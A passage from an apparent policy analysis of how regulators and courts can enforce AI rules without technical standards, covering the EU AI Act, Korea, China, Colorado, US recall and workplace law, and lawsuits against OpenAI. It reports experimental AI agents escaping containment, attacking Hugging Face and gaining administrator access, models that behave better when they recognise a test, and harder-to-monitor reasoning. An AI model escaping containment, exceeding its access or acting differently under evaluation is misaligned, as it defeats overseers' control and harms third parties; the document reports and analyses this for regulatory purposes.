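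An escape gives the Commission better evidence, because nobody needs a test method to see that containment failed. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks, not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The Commission would also have to show intent or negligence, which depends partly on what the company knew. If OpenAI knew in May that its models had reached RubyGems and tested the next ones in July with the same weakness in place, the attack on Hugging Face would look foreseeable. If it had fixed the weakness and the agents found another, the case for negligence would be weaker.

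The Commission could also start with an order. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which measures they might demand, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. An order to disconnect a test from the internet would be easier to check than an open-ended duty to reduce the risk of escape, because an inspector could look at the network. It would also give the company fair notice. Pandit warned that the company could respond by shutting the model down and moving to another. The order would therefore have to apply to the company's later models too.

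### How far the tests for dangerous capabilities are agreed

As of 2026, regulators and developers largely agree on which dangers to test for. The Commission's list, for example, overlaps with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Regulators and developers agree much less on how to test, and hardly at all on which result makes a model too dangerous to release.

| Risk | What testers can observe | What remains open |
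|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether the model breaks into a practice network | How much time, money and help to give it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Whether it answers expert questions or helps beginners with harmless laboratory work | Whether this predicts success with a real weapon |
| Loss of control | Whether it evades limits in a staged test | Whether it behaves the same way outside a test |
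| Harmful manipulation | Whether it changes volunteers' opinions or choices | How large a change is harmful |

Tests for cyberattacks give the clearest results of these, because a model either gets into the practice network or does not. Testers cannot ethically run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes. Even substitute tests are in doubt for loss of control. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about how to measure autonomy, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

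Testing methods can also go out of date. Testers often look for plans to deceive them in the reasoning a model writes as it works. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had discussed this subject, loss of control and self-improving AI at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a test that was adequate for last year's model may miss the same danger in this year's.

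Many of the results come from the companies themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

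The AI Office could start doing this without waiting for a standard, because it can demand access to models from several companies and run the same test on all of them. Suppose it tests five models on the same practice networks. Its results are close to the success rates that four of the providers reported, while the fifth provider reported 4 percent and the Office finds 40. The fifth provider would have to explain why its evaluation found so much less than the Office's when the other four came close, even though the comparison would not show how much hacking ability is too much.

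## Substitutes for a missing standard

An authority and a company can work without a harmonised standard if they have another text to judge the company by, such as the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act provides other substitutes for high-risk systems, and China, South Korea and Colorado have each chosen a different approach.

| Substitute | Who supplies the method | How fast | Legal force | Main weakness |
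|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications (EU) | The Commission | No deadline; member states vote | Presumption of conformity | Apparently unused so far |
| Guidelines (EU) | The Commission | No vote needed | Do not bind courts | A provider may ignore them |
| The provider's own account (EU) | The provider | Before sale | Compulsory, but gives no presumption | The provider picks the method |
| Outside assessment (EU) | A notified body | Case by case | Required before sale | Two bodies may judge differently |
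| Compulsory standard (China) | The state | About a year from draft to force | Binding | Suits simple, visible features |
| Guidelines, with fines on hold (South Korea) | A ministry | Around the law's start | Duties bind, but penalties are rare | Few decided cases |
| Defence for following a framework (Colorado) | A federal agency | Already available | A company could cite it in its defence | Repealed before use |

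### Common specifications

The European Commission's *Article 41*, an online copy of the provision, lists the conditions for common specifications, which are the Commission's own technical rules. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four problems must have occurred: no standards body accepted the request, the standards missed their deadline, they do not comply with the request, or they do too little to address fundamental rights. There must also be no standard for the same requirements cited in the Official Journal, or expected to be cited there "within a reasonable period".

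CEN and CENELEC missed both of their deadlines, so the Commission can easily show that the standards are late. It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable period to wait for them. Standards expected at the end of 2026 looked too late when the high-risk duties were due to start in August of that year. The first of those duties now start in December 2027, which makes waiting look more reasonable and probably makes the Commission's power under Article 41 harder to use. For general-purpose models, the Commission cannot use Article 41 at all until it requests a standard.

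Before adopting common specifications, the Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society, and member state representatives then vote on the text. The Act does not require a public enquiry or expert consensus, which should save time. But officials would still have to devise the tests and would face the same disputes over accuracy and bias as the standards committee.

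Like a cited harmonised standard, common specifications give a presumption of conformity for the requirements they cover. They also require providers that use another method to justify it as at least equivalent, which a harmonised standard does not. Suppose common specifications required providers of hiring software to test it on at least 1,000 applications. A provider that used 300 would have to justify that choice, and an authority could begin its case with the justification or the lack of one.

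The Act's recitals, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), call common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution". MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that, before legislators postponed the high-risk duties, Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted any for the Act.

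### Guidelines and the provider's own account

Under Article 96 of the Act, the Commission must write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements. Guidelines need no vote by the member states, but they can still come late. The draft guidelines on sexual deepfakes, for example, appeared on the day the ban took effect.

Guidelines work best for explaining what a word in the law means. They also help an authority prove fair notice, because a company can hardly call a reading unforeseeable if the Commission had published it. But guidelines do not bind courts, and a provider can use a different test from the one in the guidelines without having to show that it is equivalent. EU judges generally expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or explain why it has not, but national authorities, rather than the Commission, will enforce most of the high-risk duties.

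The Act also makes the provider work out its own way to comply when there is no standard. Under point 7 of Annex IV, the technical documentation must list the harmonised standards the provider applied. If the provider applied none, the documentation must describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards or specifications it used. A provider of hiring software might write that it measured accuracy against managers' ratings, compared error rates between men and women, and accepted a gap of up to three percentage points.

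This substitute doesn't depend on any committee, and an authority can immediately check whether the provider's description of its method exists. The description also commits the provider to that method, so it can't easily switch to one that makes its results look better once an authority starts asking questions. But the description creates no presumption of conformity, and the authority may still have to prove that a gap of three points is too large. No authority can demand the description yet, because the duty takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

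### Outside assessment of biometric systems

Under Article 43, if there is no standard, a notified body must assess a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies people from a distance or infers their emotions. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part.

The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not convince it, it can ask for more tests or run its own. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does this assessment instead of a private body. That authority must choose a method before the system goes into use rather than wait for a complaint.

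An assessor can consider details of the particular product that a general text can't cover. But one notified body might accept a facial recognition system that wrongly matches one person in 10,000, while another insists on no more than one in 100,000. Notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they refuse. This makes it harder for a provider to try another body after a refusal, but doesn't stop it from choosing the more lenient one in the first place.

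Legislators could extend outside assessment to hiring and credit-scoring software, whose providers assess themselves. Someone other than the provider would then check each product, but the EU is already short of notified bodies to do this, and new ones would also lack an agreed method for assessing them.

### China's labelling rule and its standard

China avoided the gap by preparing the law and the standard together. In September 2024 its internet regulator published drafts of a rule on labelling AI-made content and of a matching national standard, GB 45438-2025. The final versions followed in early 2025 and took effect on 1 September. The standard is compulsory, whereas a company in the EU could choose another method.

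The standard is precise about visible labels. For example, the text of a label on an image must be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. The standard also specifies which details the data attached to a file must include, such as who produced the content. An inspector can check all of this in minutes, and two inspectors should reach the same result.

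The same design would be much harder to use for accuracy or bias. Officials can set a minimum height for a label without knowing much about the AI system that made the picture, but they could not set an error limit for hiring software that way. People can also remove even a precisely specified label by cropping out the text or stripping the attached data. The labelling rule only encourages hidden watermarks, which can be harder to remove.

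### South Korea's pause on fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users about generative and "high-impact" AI and manage the risks of high-impact systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT rejected calls to suspend these duties but promised flexible enforcement, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

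The ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American guide for exporters. The law firm Shin & Kim says the pause also covers corrective orders. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry makes exceptions for deaths, human rights violations and national damage.

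Companies had little time to prepare because comments on the detailed rules closed on 22 December 2025, a month before the law took effect, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The ministry then published guidelines on subjects such as labelling and impact assessment, and opened a help desk.

The help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, according to the Korean newspaper report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact. Some of the confusion comes from the guidelines. They let a company mark content invisibly, but only if it also tells users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this removes much of the benefit of an invisible mark.

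A technical standard could specify the form of a label but not which companies the law covers. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and therefore has no duty to tell applicants about the software. Kang wants the law to rule out this reading. Seon Ji-won, a law professor quoted by 조, wants binding law to define the "significant impact" that makes a system high-impact, because people can reasonably disagree about what the term means.

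Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the law between 22 June and 3 August, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would make AI developers responsible for machine-readable marks and the services that use their models responsible for visible ones. Another would exempt simple editing, such as correcting colours.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the pause and quotes official documents that describe its intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The fines are also small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $21,000, for failures such as not telling users about AI or ignoring a corrective order. Poor risk management is not on Cooley's list, so the ministry would probably have to order a correction before it could fine a company for that.

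The pause still has an advantage over the EU's postponement because the duties already bind companies, and legislators have learned from companies' questions which parts of the law are unclear. But the ministry is deciding few cases, so when the pause ends, in late January 2027 at the earliest, companies will have few examples of what the ministry considers a breach.

### Colorado's defence for following a framework

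In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the law did not define a test for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offered companies a defence if they followed a recognised risk management framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. The best-known example was the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company using AI for important decisions could also show reasonable care through a programme consistent with that framework.

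Because the framework already existed, Colorado didn't have to wait for a committee to write a standard. But the framework is a guide to managing risk, not a test method. It calls for companies to measure harmful bias without specifying which measure to use or how much bias is acceptable. A company could have followed it carefully and still sold hiring software with very different selection rates for two groups. However, the defence was weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity in one respect, because a company that relies on a defence normally has to prove it.

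No court decided how well this worked. After a challenge to the law, a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry that the law was too prescriptive. The replacement drops the duty of care, the required risk management programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It leaves discrimination to existing law.

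An authority can check most of the new duties from records. From 1 January 2027, developers must document their systems, and companies must tell people when such a system helps to decide about a job, a loan or housing. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain it plainly within 30 days, and the person can ask for human review. Companies must keep records for at least three years. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

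Even this simpler law had late rules. The state issued interim draft rules on 6 October 2026, less than three months before the law was due to start, and said that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that such a statement does not bind the state. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked for the rules to apply no sooner than 12 months after they are final. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that the start date had not changed as of 20 November.

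### Objections to methods written by officials

One objection to a quick substitute is that it may lock in a poor method. If the Commission adopted a weak test for bias in hiring software, providers would collect data and design products to pass it. They would have a reason to oppose a better test, and the people drafting the standard might copy the existing test. Official tests can stay in use after evidence shows their faults, as the CPSC's small-parts cylinder did.

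The AI Act provides ways to replace or correct common specifications. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal any common specifications that cover the same requirements. Member states can also report faults in the specifications, which the Commission can then amend. These safeguards work only if someone finishes the standard or reports a fault, and companies that have already paid for one set of tests may have to pay for another. But waiting for a harmonised standard does not guarantee a better method, especially since CEN and CENELEC allowed some of their drafts to skip the final vote.

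Critics can also object that rules written by officials lack the consensus of a standards body. Engineers who build and test AI systems know which methods work, and companies may be more willing to accept a test their own experts helped write. Officials working alone can make basic mistakes, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission did with its "bite test" for party horns.

Officials can work with industry and standards bodies when they write a substitute for a missing standard. Regulators developed the small-parts cylinder from the toy industry's proposals, and common specifications would go through a forum in which CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats. Consensus in a standards committee is also limited, because it includes only the people who can afford to take part.

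Consensus is most useful for technical questions, such as how to draw a fair sample of job applications. The limit on how many qualified people a hiring tool may wrongly reject is partly a political question, and officials who answer to elected politicians have a better claim to decide it than a private committee. The draft risk management standard leaves such limits to each provider, so common specifications could set them.

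Once the Commission cites a standard for a requirement in the Official Journal, Article 41 no longer allows common specifications for that requirement. If the Commission wants to set limits on acceptable risk itself, it must first refuse to cite the risk management standard, or exclude the part on acceptable risk from the citation.

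## General safety duties, recalls and lawsuits

Common specifications, guidelines and the other substitutes for standards give an authority a text to judge a product by. Some laws let an authority act without such a text. They impose a general duty to make a product or workplace safe, and the authority has to prove in each case that something was dangerous. American vehicle law combines this kind of duty with precise tests in a single statute, which makes it useful for comparing the two approaches.

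### The crash dummy's neck

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the federal government issue "safety standards" for cars. Despite the name, these are binding rules, and the act requires the government to state them "in objective terms". In 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule that would have made carmakers protect occupants in a crash without the occupants having to do anything, which in practice meant airbags. The agency didn't want to rely on seat belts because few people wore them. To check a car, a tester would run it into a barrier at 30 miles an hour and measure the forces on dummies inside.

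Several carmakers challenged the rule in *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the agency on most points and held that it could require technology that carmakers had not finished developing. But the court rejected the dummy because the rule relied on a technical standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers that let the dummy's neck be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible. The neck affects the forces on the head, so a car could pass with one dummy and fail with another, even if both met the standard. The chest and head had similar problems.

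The Sixth Circuit explained that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that instruments rather than people's opinions must decide the outcome. NHTSA had promised to disregard a failed government test if the carmaker's own test showed a pass and the dummies accounted for the difference. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the difference. It told NHTSA to specify a better dummy and to delay the airbag deadline until a reasonable time afterwards.

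NHTSA lost this point even though a technical standard existed. The engineers had written it for research, and their own committee said it could serve only as a guide. Something similar could happen to an authority that uses a research benchmark to test an AI system.

Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought the act required the injury limits to be objective, but not the device that measures them, and that the government could make carmakers help develop the dummy. He warned that the ruling would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely. NHTSA created new dummy specifications in 1973, according to a paper by Rhule on the agency's website. Front airbags became compulsory in new cars only in the late 1990s. The dummy accounts for only part of that delay. According to a later ruling, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, the 1972 rule "foundered both in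 the courts and in Congress".

### Broken wheels and skidding cars

The same act requires manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects and, since 1974, to repair most of them free of charge. The act has no test for deciding what counts as a defect. *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) concerned a type of wheel that General Motors (GM) had installed on pickup trucks from model years 1960 to 1965. Some of the roughly 810,000 wheels broke suddenly. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, or about 0.05 percent of the wheels. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one.

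The D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle part is defective if a "significant number" of failures occur in normal operation. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the parts sold. Whether it is significant depends on how often comparable parts fail and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part. If a part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why it failed.

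GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The D.C. Circuit ruled that normal operation includes misuse that a manufacturer can foresee, and GM's own lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". There were enough failures that GM had to explain them, but it could still win by proving that they came from abuse nobody could have foreseen. Some of the government's witnesses had carried very heavy loads, so the court sent the case back for a trial on that question.

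In the 1980s, the government alleged that the rear wheels of a GM car locked too early during braking and made the car skid. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a federal district court in Washington applied the same test but ruled for GM. The D.C. Circuit upheld the result in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), contrasting the government's "circumstantial evidence" with the broken wheels of the earlier case. Cars skid for many reasons, including wet roads, so a driver's report of a skid does not by itself show a defect.

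Complaints about AI chatbots can also leave the cause of the harm unclear. A saved conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide is clear evidence of a defect. But if a user has a breakdown after months of ordinary conversations, a defect is harder to show because the breakdown may have other causes.

### Tesla's recall of Autopilot

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change the software of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot can steer within a lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA had investigated for more than two years and reviewed over 900 crashes, and was concerned that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

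No federal rule specified how a car must check a driver's attention or how often the check may fail, but NHTSA could still treat Tesla's weak checks as a defect. Since the GM ruling, foreseeable misuse has counted as part of normal operation, so drivers' inattention could count even though Tesla's instructions told them to pay attention. In 2016, NHTSA had told manufacturers to expect some drivers to become distracted while a system steers. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but it agreed to issue an update with more warnings and stricter checks.

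Four months later, after some updated cars had crashed, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough. That is harder to decide than whether the original software was dangerous, which a pattern of crashes can show. No driver-assistance system prevents every crash, so a few crashes after an update don't show whether it reduced the danger. NHTSA got Tesla to act without an agreed test, but it needs one to judge the repair, because it has to know how often drivers still stop paying attention and how often is too often.

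### The general duty to protect workers

American workplace law also combines specific rules with a general duty. Employers must follow the detailed rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They must also keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

OSHA's manual for inspectors, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller summarises it, requires proof of four things:

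1. The employer exposed its workers to a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing death or serious harm, or was likely to.
4. A feasible and useful way to correct the hazard existed.

An accident may be evidence of a hazard, but it does not prove a violation. OSHA cannot use the general duty when one of its specific rules already covers the hazard.

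Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* summarises the case that the requirement for a feasible remedy comes from. A foreman was riding on the running board of a loader at a building site when its engine stalled on a dirt ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled and killed him. The company had a policy against riding on equipment. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit accepted that such riding was a recognised hazard but overturned the citation, because the government had not named particular further steps the company should have taken, such as better training or supervision, and shown that they were feasible and likely to help. The court reasoned that an employer cannot prevent every reckless act by its workers.

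A hazard can count as recognised if safety experts in the industry commonly know about it or if the particular employer knew about it. An employer can learn of a hazard from its own tests, even if the industry has no code on the subject. The hazard does not have to be visible. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a citation for lead in the air of a smelter in Omaha, although inspectors needed instruments to detect it.

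But a citation fails if neither the employer nor its industry recognized the hazard. The OSHRC, the independent commission that decides disputes over OSHA's citations, rejected a citation against an employer whose workers had no safety belts while rigging equipment about 125 feet above the ground. The evidence did not show that the employer or its industry considered that practice hazardous.

The main practical difference between the general duty and a specific safety rule is who has to prove whether a precaution is feasible. Under the general duty, the government must prove that it is. In *Ace Sheeting and Repair Company v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission*, an employer argued that the government has the same burden under a specific rule. The court disagreed, holding that once a rule prescribes a precaution, the employer has to show that it could not follow the rule.

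This test would suit some AI cases well. AI companies publish long accounts of the dangers they see in their own models, so an authority could easily show that they recognised a hazard. Whether it could also prove that a feasible remedy existed would depend on the hazard. An engineer can explain to a judge how to disconnect a test from the internet, but nobody can yet name a comparably specific step that reliably stops a model from deceiving its users.

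### The EU's general product safety rules

The EU's general safety duty for consumer products, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has required companies to sell only safe products since December 2024. It applies to risks that more specific EU laws do not cover. A product is safe if, in normal or foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection.

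The regulation tells authorities what to use if there is no suitable standard:

1. If the Official Journal cites a European standard for the risk, a product that follows it benefits from a presumption that it is safe.
2. If there is no such standard, a product benefits from the same presumption if it meets the health and safety law of the member state where the company sells it.
3. If neither exists, the authority considers other evidence. This includes other European, international and national standards, voluntary certification, Commission guidelines, codes of good practice, the state of the art and the safety that consumers can reasonably expect.

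The regulation does not rank the evidence in the last step, so an authority and a company can each rely on whichever evidence supports their position. The presumption does not prevent an authority from acting against a product that meets a standard if there is evidence that the product is dangerous. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, its Article 82 will give authorities a similar power over systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

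A kitchen gadget with a built-in AI assistant might tell people to preserve meat in a way that can cause botulism. Laws on electrical and radio equipment deal mainly with dangers such as shocks, so general safety rules could cover the dangerous advice. No standard for AI cooking advice exists, but an authority could compare the instructions with the advice of food safety agencies. It could order the company to correct or recall the gadget without first deciding how accurate a cooking assistant has to be.

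The regulation lists a product's ability to learn and change among the things an authority should consider. It is less certain that the rules cover an app sold without a device, because the definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not mention software. Even if they do, they would not help with hiring software, because employers rather than consumers buy it and an unfair rejection is not the kind of safety risk the regulation addresses.

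### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits can also apply general duties to AI. The California Attorney General's complaint, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on two old, broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the health, property or comfort of a considerable number of people. Neither law mentions AI or requires a particular test.

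OpenAI itself announced the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody disputes that it happened. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems.

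No court has made findings on these allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

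The claim that OpenAI misled the public is probably the easier one to prove. The state can compare what the company said about its monitoring with the company's logs, much as it would compare a company's conduct with its safety framework under SB 53. It only needs to show that the company did less monitoring than it said, not establish how much monitoring is enough.

The nuisance claim requires a court to decide how much danger is too much. California courts have done this before. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld much of a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Other courts are more cautious. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers, partly because it thought legislators should set such policies. California's case against OpenAI resembles a traditional nuisance more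 closely than either of those cases, because the alleged danger comes from the company's own operations and not from a product it sold.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change practices has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" data security. The court found the order unenforceable because it did not specify what the company had to do. That decision does not bind California's courts, but an order to "test models safely" would have the same problem, unlike an order to disconnect the tests from the internet.

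### Other lawsuits over AI

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups list five practices they consider unlawful, including work on AI that improves itself and on superintelligence. The defendants had not responded by 13 November, and no court had ruled.

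The groups rely heavily on the companies' own words. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are good evidence that the companies know of the danger, but they do not show that developing the models breaks the law. A company can also answer that it warned about the risk in order to reduce it.

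Unlike the Attorney General, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice in order to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They may be able to do so, because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The groups want a halt, which they argue is the only effective precaution because no reliable method of controlling these models exists. A judge may be reluctant to stop a whole industry's research on the basis of a general law.

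At least eight states have sued over harm to people who used ChatGPT, according to Boone. They allege, among other things, that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Florida was the first state to sue. Its complaint contains ten claims, and its Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance.

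Product liability would help plaintiffs most if courts treated a chatbot as a product, because plaintiffs could then argue that its design is defective. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described such claims as "untested theories" when discussing an earlier private suit against OpenAI. The plaintiffs in that suit also argued that ChatGPT effectively practised psychotherapy without a licence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

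Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

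A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can decide this without a standard, as with the general safety rules. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very difficult when an AI company controls all the technical evidence. The directive therefore allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

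The AI Act's high-risk requirements could help people who sue over defective products. For example, a medical device might miss a woman's tumour because its AI had too little training data from women. Once the Act applies to such devices, the court would presume that the device was defective if the patient proved that the data breached Article 10. But without an agreed method for assessing the data, proving a breach may be as hard for the patient as for an authority. The patient may do better by asking the court to order disclosure of evidence.

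The directive does not cover some of the harms that worry legislators most. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so an applicant rejected by faulty hiring software must use other laws. Companies cannot claim either, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July attack. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

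### Rare disasters and slow cases

These tools mostly work after something has gone wrong. NHTSA needed hundreds of crashes to build its case on Autopilot, and a liability claim requires an injured person. An authority can act on near misses, since a broken wheel is evidence of a defect even if the driver is unhurt, but it still needs failures it can count or examine.

That can suit AI products with many users. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10 million, it does so about 3,650 times a year. Each user faces a tiny risk, yet an authority could collect as many failures as the government had examples of broken wheels. But a disaster that might happen once in 20 years leaves no series of failures to count, and waiting for the first disaster would defeat the purpose of the law. An authority would have to persuade a judge that smaller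 incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, point to something worse.

The cases are also slow. A letter from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader prompted the investigation of GM's wheels in 1968. The government ordered GM to notify the remaining owners in 1970, and the appeals court was still considering what "defect" meant in 1975, when the newest trucks were about ten years old. GM had meanwhile replaced about 66,000 wheels under a settlement, so the delay did not leave every owner at risk. An AI company may replace a model within months, so an authority that needs years for a case would have to target the company's practices rather than one model.

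Companies have to guess what an authority will accept. NHTSA declined to define a safety defect in a general rule, and the "significant number" test depends on the facts of each case, so a truck maker cannot calculate in advance how many broken wheels will make a recall necessary. This uncertainty is less of a problem for recalls than for fines, because a recall removes a danger, while a fine punishes a company that may have lacked fair notice. A recall can still be very expensive, though less so when the company can fix the defect with a software update.

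### Learning from decided cases

Supporters of general duties can answer that companies gradually learn from decided cases what the law expects. The ruling on GM's wheels established that foreseeable misuse counts, and NHTSA applied the idea to inattentive drivers in its 2016 guidance, so Tesla should have known about it by the time of the Autopilot recall. National Realty similarly established that OSHA's inspectors must identify a feasible remedy. Case law also develops from real failures, many of which a standards committee would have to anticipate.

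This answer works well for old industries with many decided cases, but the Autopilot recall came 48 years after the ruling on the wheels. AI has few rulings so far, and many suits will probably settle without any explanation of what the company should have done. Judges also decide only the dispute before them. A court could rule that a company was wrong to run dangerous agents without proper monitoring, and every other developer would learn from that. But a court is unlikely to work out how many hours of testing a new model needs.

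Court cases are therefore better at identifying clearly careless conduct than at defining how much care is enough. Identifying such conduct would still help with the containment of experimental models, because SB 53 leaves each company to write its own rules and the Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models. If California's case reaches a judgment, the court may be the first to decide what precautions a developer must take before running an experimental model.

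## Product laws that waited for their standards

EU product laws usually set requirements that a product must meet before sale, whereas recalls and lawsuits mostly deal with products that have already failed. Legislators have often passed these laws years before the matching technical standards were ready. They handled the delay differently in each of the laws on construction products, radio equipment, medical devices and cybersecurity.

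| Product law | Adopted | Standards | What applied in between | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction products | December 1988 | First one adopted in 2000, for cement | National rules | CE marking, as standards arrived |
| Radio equipment (cybersecurity) | Directive in 2014, list of products in 2021 | Cited in January 2025, with restrictions | Other radio rules, but no cybersecurity duties | Duties from August 2025 |
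| Medical devices | April 2017 | First five cited in July 2021 | Older directives until May 2021, then the new duties | More time for older devices |
| Cyber Resilience Act | October 2024 | First one published in November 2026 | Reporting duties since September 2026 | Design duties due in December 2027 |

### Eleven years for cement

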